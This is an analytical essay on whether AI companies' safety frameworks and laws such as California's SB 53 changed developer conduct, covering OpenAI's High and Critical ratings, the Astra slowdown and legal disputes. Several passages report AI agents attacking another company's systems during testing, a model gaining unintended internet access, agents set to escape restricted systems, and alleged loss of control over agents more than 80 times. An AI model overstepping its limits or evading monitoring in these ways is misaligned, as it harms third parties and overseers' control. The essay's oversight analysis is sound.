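In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It was the first product OpenAI had classed as High for biological risk (Fortune, 2025). Under the Preparedness Framework, the rating required OpenAI to have strong safeguards against misuse before release, and strong security against theft.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the company did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High and activated the safeguards. Three months earlier, OpenAI had written that its models were safe to release because of their own limitations. It could no longer rely on that argument for biology, so safe release now depended on the safeguards working.

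The test scores don't fully explain the timing of the High rating. On OpenAI's tests of dangerous abilities, ChatGPT agent did about as well as o3, which the company had released in April without a High rating. The agent's tools may have made the difference. Or the safeguards may have been ready by July but not in April, since OpenAI had announced in June that it was strengthening them as its models approached the threshold. In that case, the framework may still have prompted the safeguards, but the model's abilities did not determine when they became compulsory.

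It is hard to say how much of a burden the rating was for OpenAI. At launch OpenAI also switched off the agent's memory and restricted its network access, but these were ordinary security measures to stop attackers from hiding instructions in web pages, so they don't count as burdens of the framework. The clearest sign that OpenAI would accept some burden is that it gave the same precautionary rating to the reasoning version of GPT-5, a model meant for everyday use in ChatGPT.

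*Risky Business*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the rating as a model for other developers. OpenAI did take the precaution, but its framework may not have been the only cause. Anthropic had activated ASL-3 two months earlier, and OpenAI would have looked careless if it had released a similar model without comparable filters. If that influenced OpenAI, its conduct changed partly because of Anthropic's framework.

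### Astra

The Critical threshold was supposed to have much heavier consequences. If a model reaches it, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified strong enough safeguards. A model that OpenAI only expects to reach that level also needs extra safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in its Astra model, and it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. The company tightened security, began monitoring Astra wherever it worked as an agent, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the framework required the slowdown.

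OpenAI slowed work on Astra but did not halt it. If the duty to halt begins only when OpenAI decides that a model is Critical, the company did what its framework required. If the duty also covers a model that is probably Critical, OpenAI should have halted work until it had specified the standard. It was still defining some of the requirements in the following weeks.

On September 1 OpenAI rated Astra Critical and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI therefore never officially had a Critical model without adequate safeguards, the situation for which the framework's halt rule was written. The company had started to act 25 days earlier, on a suspicion. That was much better than waiting for proof, but it means the halt, the framework's firmest rule, is still untested.

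The costs were larger than in either of the earlier cases. In August OpenAI said that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays". It said monitoring a model took roughly 20 percent as much computing as running it. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass this cost on to customers directly, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

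OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Someone using ChatGPT might have to approve a flagged action, while a task running through OpenAI's programming interface would stop.

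OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and a determined attacker can try more than once, so even with the higher refusal rate, much still depends on the other layers of protection.

### What the accident explains

Weeks before the Astra announcement, OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during testing. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's conduct in August therefore has two possible causes, and the company's own accounts of them differ slightly.

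On August 18 OpenAI said it was slowing its work because of both the incident and Astra's possible rating. The slowdown included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On September 1 OpenAI described the pause as a response to the incident, meant to harden its training systems. The later account is more specific, so the framework should get little credit for the pause. OpenAI also kept its largest training run on hold until August 28 while it set stricter conditions for the training environment.

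We can trace a smaller measure to the threshold with more confidence. OpenAI says that after determining on August 7 that Astra might be Critical, it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. For other strong models, it required such monitoring only in training and tests. The extra rule began with Astra's rating and applied to Astra, and the Hugging Face incident does not explain why Astra should be treated differently. Still, a sensible company might have monitored its most capable model most closely even without a threshold.

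The accident also exposed a limit of the framework. OpenAI had treated some models as High in cybersecurity since February, and the framework required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of such models. Yet before the incident, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover all the training and other runs in which models used tools. Perhaps OpenAI did not count those runs as large-scale internal use. The embarrassing accident led OpenAI to widen its monitoring within weeks, which the written rule had not done.

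### Restraint without a threshold

In September a research model at OpenAI gained limited access to the internet through a configuration error. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted systems, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The company said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

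This pause seems to have stopped more work than the Critical rating in August did. It covered reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models, whereas the rating stopped only some of the work on one model. OpenAI gave the incident, not a capability threshold, as its reason for the pause.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra was similar. In November the company said that it holds back models like this one "when we need more time to meet our safety standards". It said its releases had slowed because of new requirements, including safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. It did not attribute the decision to a new threshold. In September it had said it was still working on a framework to codify such practices, so it changed its conduct first and planned to write the rule afterwards. Once the framework exists, readers could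 easily credit it with restraint that came before it.

The older Preparedness Framework may still have helped indirectly. The Safety Advisory Group already existed under it, and OpenAI says the group may review decisions to move a model from one stage to the next. A company with experienced reviewers can probably respond to an accident faster than one that has to find them. This is a real benefit, but it is different from a threshold forcing anyone to stop.

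Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a broader reason in August. He said the company had always promised to act if abilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). A company could hold that principle without publishing any thresholds. Days earlier, Anthropic had said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its August Risk Report.

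In 2026, Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview. Its policy required a delay only for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate top-level research, and Anthropic had not judged any of its models to be that capable. The limited release therefore seems to have gone beyond the policy's promises to delay, which is to the company's credit but is weak evidence that the policy works. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 is no evidence that the policy works, because the US government imposed it.

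### When the tests do not settle it

OpenAI sets "indicative" scores for its automated tests in advance. Its Safety Advisory Group then considers the results and how reliable the tests are, and reaches what the framework calls a "holistic judgment". It may also ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies. OpenAI accepts that any single round of testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

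There are good reasons not to let one test automatically decide whether a model has reached a threshold, but this lets developers draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose a model answers most written questions about pathogens correctly. A developer that wants to avoid the threshold can truthfully say that written answers are not laboratory skill. It is equally true, as a cautious developer can reply, that the model might do better with tools and that nobody has shown it is safe.

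The result then depends on how the rule treats doubt. Suppose the evidence suggests a 30 percent chance that a model has crossed the threshold. The developer must apply safeguards if the rule requires them unless it is 95 percent sure the model is below the threshold, but not if the rule requires them only when the model has more likely than not crossed it. Anthropic's 2025 rule was closer to the stricter version. OpenAI's text is less clear, since it says that work on safeguards will start when a model "appears likely" to cross. OpenAI was more cautious than that wording when it rated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as High, so those decisions are better evidence of the company's caution than of the text's strictness.

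Anthropic has also decided, despite doubts, that a threshold had not been crossed. In February 2026 it struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its lower research threshold, but concluded that the model had not, and removed the threshold later that month. In August it reached a similar conclusion about the weapons threshold it had rewritten in May. Either judgment may have been correct. Together with the precautionary cases, they show that a company unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold may take precautions or carry on without them.

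The precautionary cases are also limited as evidence because each company could still sell its model. Anthropic even kept the right to remove the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4 if further tests showed they were not needed, which made it easier to declare a possible crossing. No developer has yet declared a threshold crossed when doing so would have kept a finished model off the market indefinitely, which is when the pressure Karnofsky described would be greatest.

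### How to find out what the frameworks changed

Nobody can observe what these companies would have done without their frameworks, but some evidence would make one answer more likely than another.

| Evidence | Would support the framework as the cause | Would suggest another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Early requests for money and staff | They cite a threshold the company expected to reach | They cite customers, rivals or the press |
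| Launch plans | The company gave up an earlier date because safeguards were not ready | The planned date never moved |
| Dangers dropped from a framework | Work on them shrinks afterwards | Work on them continues as before |
| Developers without a framework | They lack similar safeguards at similar levels of ability | They add the same safeguards at about the same time |

Much of the first two kinds of evidence probably exists already. OpenAI promises in its framework to document the reports its advisers receive, along with their decisions and reasons. Such records are most useful if written before the outcome was known. A memo from early 2025 asking for ten engineers because Opus 4 could not launch without a filter would be better evidence than any later statement about forcing functions. A company could go further by giving an outside reviewer its planned launch date and safeguards before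 the dangerous-capability tests begin, so that the reviewer could see what the results changed.

OpenAI accidentally created a test of whether its framework drives its work when it dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and kept biological weapons. If the framework does drive its work, spending on persuasion risks should have fallen since then relative to spending on biological ones. If both continued much as before, the framework probably matters less than OpenAI implies. Only OpenAI has the figures, and a relative fall could also reflect a change in how dangerous it thinks persuasion is.

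Researchers tested Responsible Care by comparing participants with non-participants, but that method works less well for AI safety frameworks. DeepSeek and Mistral had no framework in 2026, but they also differ from Anthropic and OpenAI in many other ways. DeepSeek, for example, publishes its models' weights, so people can run the models without any filter that the company puts around its own service. Anthropic also says that some other companies built weapons classifiers similar to its own. If they copied Anthropic, its policy may have changed conduct well beyond the company. A simple comparison would then understate the policy's effect, because the copying makes developers with and without frameworks look more alike.

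Legal requirements also make the later cases harder to interpret. OpenAI had published its document on Californian and European requirements in May 2026, so by the time it rated Astra it had legal as well as voluntary reasons to be careful. The ASL-3 decision of May 2025 is therefore a clearer test of the voluntary frameworks, although the Astra decision involved a greater sacrifice. A reviewer with access like METR's at Anthropic could start by asking for the planning documents from spring 2025.

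## Laws that hold developers to frameworks they write themselves

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has required large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The law seriously weakens the claim that nothing binds these companies, but they still write the rules it enforces and can change them at any time.

### What California requires

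SB 53, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. These include its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its models internally. The legislature did not specify where to set the thresholds or which safeguards are good enough. A company could probably satisfy the provision on outside assessors by writing that it consults them when it sees fit.

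California's legislature defined the harm that frameworks must address. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a much higher threshold for severe harm, so a company could follow it perfectly and still neglect incidents that California counts as catastrophic.

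Under SB 53, a company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. This rule would probably have made OpenAI explain some of the changes it left out of its list in April 2025, though the statute does not define "material". But a company could loosen a rule on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish its reasons a month later. SB 53 therefore discourages companies from openly breaking a promise but does little to stop them from revising it first.

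The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders were involved by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified model. It can do this in a system card. This rule would have made it hard for Google to release Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, because making a model available for others to use counts as deploying it. The rule exempts releases whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, and a company might try to claim this exemption for an "experimental" release.

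Other reports go to state officials and stay confidential. The company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident count only after a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts before any harm occurs if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

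The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI may not have had to report it under SB 53. The following month, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked the state to fill part of this gap by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security.

Under SB 53, a company that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For the smallest company subject to the law's heavier duties, the penalty for one violation is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The law gives nobody the power to block a release. No inspector routinely checks whether companies comply, so the attorney general has to learn of a breach from the company's own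 publications, outsiders or staff.

SB 53 makes it easier for staff to speak up. Employees who assess or manage the most serious risks can report violations to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. The company must also give them an anonymous internal channel and update them monthly on what it has done. Still, Short and Toffel found that facilities kept their promises more often when regulators monitored them closely and did not threaten them. SB 53 adds a threat of enforcement but very little monitoring.

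### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's law closely. The developer writes the framework, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees the reporting, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike California's law, Illinois' SB 315 provides for independent audits, starting in 2028. An auditor could discover that a company skipped a promised test even if nobody leaked it, but could object to a useless test only if the job includes judging the framework itself.

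The European Union's AI Act sets duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how companies can meet them. GovAI notes that the code's safety and security chapter covers much the same topics as the companies' frameworks. A company that signs the code still writes its own framework, but follows a more detailed template than California's list of subjects.

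Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, that is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

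| Law | Who writes the content | Who checks | What can happen on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer, on ten required subjects | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can investigate | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The developer | A state office receives reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer, within the code's template | The European Commission | Fines of up to 3 percent of turnover, or an order to restrict the model |

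The critics' complaint that no outsider can stop a release is no longer true in Europe, at least in law. California's SB 53 still gives no outsider the power to stop one, though the state has other laws it can use.

### The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first reported test of SB 53 came within weeks and involved GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software that OpenAI released on February 5, 2026. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the High level in cybersecurity, but that this was the first launch it was treating as High in that area.

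OpenAI had promised not to release a model rated High without safeguards, and it did apply some. Fortune (2026) quotes its list, which includes safety training, automated monitoring and a programme that gives advanced abilities only to trusted users. These measures are mainly meant to stop people from misusing the model. The Midas Project complained about a different promise, which also requires safeguards against misalignment once a model is rated High in cybersecurity.

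OpenAI replied that these extra safeguards are necessary only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had stated that condition in the system card. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the card clarified what it had always meant. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy and said it was confident it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the same documents, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

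OpenAI could lawfully have changed its framework to add the new condition, but SB 53 would have required it to publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. Explaining the condition only in a system card does not meet that requirement, so OpenAI's legal position depends on the condition having been part of the framework from the start. That position is difficult because OpenAI also calls the wording ambiguous, and a reader in January could not have known which meaning it would choose in February.

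Even if OpenAI's reading is right, its claim that the model fell short on long-range autonomy is open to question. The company admits that it has no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relies on proxy tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also treated doubt inconsistently. When it was unsure whether the model had reached High in cybersecurity, it assumed that it had, but when it was unsure about autonomy, it relied on imperfect tests and its experts' judgment to conclude that the model fell short. Only that conclusion exempted it from the disputed safeguards.

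The Midas Project's reading seems better, but no court has ruled on it. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the state has not since announced a penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### California sues on other grounds

In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it might have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection law. By the end of September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena. His office said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws.

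Bonta sued on November 16. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. He alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that its safeguards were robust.

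OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesperson told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the state was singling the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also pointed to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

Under the older laws, Bonta is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and to give up any profits from the practices he objects to. An SB 53 case over a broken framework can produce only a fine. The legislature wrote SB 53 to add to companies' existing duties, so he did not have to choose between it and the older laws. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that a private class action over the same attack does cite SB 53, though private plaintiffs can't collect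 the law's penalties.

If Bonta's deception claim succeeds, a voluntary safety promise will carry legal risk even if no special law refers to it. By itself, that would give companies a reason to promise nothing. SB 53 prevents the largest developers from doing that by requiring them to publish a framework, but they can still fill it with vague promises.

### Whether the law rewards vague promises

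The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of a breach only because OpenAI had written a fairly definite rule. If OpenAI had written that it "may" apply extra safeguards, using the discretionary wording common in other frameworks, it would have had no rule to break. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 requires little: a company adopts a plan of its choice, can change it as needed, and must not violate it or lie about it. Critics can reasonably object that a law like this punishes the companies that make the clearest promises.

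The fine alone is a weak reason to write vaguely, because a penalty too small to make a company keep its promises is also too small to make it rewrite them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer promises four rounds of tests a year and has a one-in-ten chance of missing each, so it misses 0.4 rounds a year on average. If the state caught every lapse and always imposed the maximum fine of $1 million, the developer would pay an average of $400,000 a year. It could avoid this by promising only to test "regularly", but for a company with $500 million in revenue, the saving would be 0.08 percent of revenue.

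A company's lawyers would probably worry more about the rest of a lawsuit, such as the state demanding internal documents and reporters writing that the company broke a safety law. SB 53 adds to that worry because it excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but has no similar excuse for failing to follow a framework. A company that finishes a promised test three days late, as Anthropic once did, has violated the law if its framework sets the deadline, but not otherwise.

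Anthropic's documents are the best evidence that the incentive is real. Stelling and colleagues found that the Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations, is less comprehensive than its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The objection predicts this, since a company takes less risk by promising more in the document that the state is less likely to enforce.

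But a less comprehensive document isn't necessarily vaguer, and Anthropic may simply have left out subjects that the law doesn't ask about. SaferAI could test this better by scoring both documents on the same 65 criteria and checking whether the compliance document makes less firm promises, as well as whether it covers less.

The timing of other changes only partly supports the objection. OpenAI weakened several commitments in April 2025, and xAI changed "would" to "may" that August, before Newsom signed SB 53. Developers didn't need a legal penalty to loosen their rules, though companies that expected a law might have been preparing for it. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but it already had a separate compliance document, so the law gave it less reason to weaken its voluntary framework. The reasons it gave concerned its rivals.

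Legal requirements can also lead a company to promise more, as seems to have happened in May 2026, when OpenAI covered harmful manipulation in a document it wrote for regulators.

A company that writes a separate framework to comply with SB 53 may still be legally accountable for its voluntary policy. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and Anthropic's voluntary policy seems to fit that definition too, so a court might hold the company to both documents. Even if it didn't, SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. Anthropic could lawfully weaken its voluntary policy, but it would risk violating SB 53 if it claimed to follow the policy while ignoring it.

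The state could give developers less reason to write vaguely without writing the frameworks itself. When an insurance policy is ambiguous, courts often interpret it in the policyholder's favor because the insurer wrote it. If courts treated frameworks the same way, OpenAI would gain nothing by calling its wording ambiguous. Legislators could also require a date or a number for a few basic promises, such as how often a company tests its models, and lower the penalty for small lapses that a company reports itself.

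### The White House accord

The federal government has so far chosen voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company is to have controls over its models, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that makes sure problems are fixed.

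Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. This could cover more than the yearly review in Anthropic's policy, which looks only at procedure. An auditor who applies this standard literally could report that a company installed its weapons filter on time but that the filter doesn't stop anyone. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government doesn't appoint the auditor and that the accord sets no common testing method. Each company also decides what its controls are intended to do. The auditor reports to the company's board committee, so the public might never see the findings.

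The White House announced no mechanism for enforcing the accord, which Trump described as "morally binding". A company that falsely claimed its safeguards had been audited might still face a suit like Bonta's for deceiving the public, but one that quietly did nothing would probably face only criticism. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

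The accord is voluntary, so it can't override SB 53, which is a state law. A federal statute could, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. If Congress passed a weak national law that overrode state laws, American developers could have fewer enforceable duties than they do now.

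### What lawmakers took from the companies

In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislators wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of frameworks as an industry best practice. They added in the same paragraph that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public, and that reporting should therefore be mandatory. This suggests that the frameworks had not made California's lawmakers complacent, since they used them as a model but considered them insufficient.

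On one reading, the voluntary documents prepared the way for law, much as Evan Hubinger had hoped in 2023. They gave legislators a vocabulary of thresholds, safeguards and assessments, and showed that companies could publish such documents without being ruined. That mattered because Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 was meant to carry out their report. An analysis for the California Assembly describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and as taking a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

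The opposite reading is that the companies got a law that suited them. Legislators let developers decide what the frameworks would contain, much as employers in Lauren Edelman's account helped define the laws they were supposed to obey. A version of SB 53 described in an earlier California Assembly analysis would have required outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own protocols. The enacted law does not require these audits. The law firm Steptoe also notes that the final version was narrower than initial proposals, which had included third-party audits and a "kill switch" for some AI systems.

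In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. But SB 53 lets a developer follow a federal standard in place of the state's only when reporting incidents, and only if the state finds the federal standard at least substantially equivalent.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, the company called for a stronger version of the law. Fortune cites an expert who thought a stricter version might also hold back OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI made the request a month after the Hugging Face attack, when it had good reason to look responsible. But monitoring during training is a sensible requirement whatever OpenAI's motive, and without that requirement, SB 53 might not have covered the attack.

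The companies' frameworks clearly shaped the form of the law, but they are a weaker explanation for why its requirements are so light. Trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed even an early version of SB 53, which they would be very unlikely to have done if the industry had written it. Newsom's veto is a more direct explanation, because it showed legislators that he would reject a stricter bill. Blaming the frameworks would require evidence that he, or enough legislators, would have accepted outside audits if the companies had never published them.
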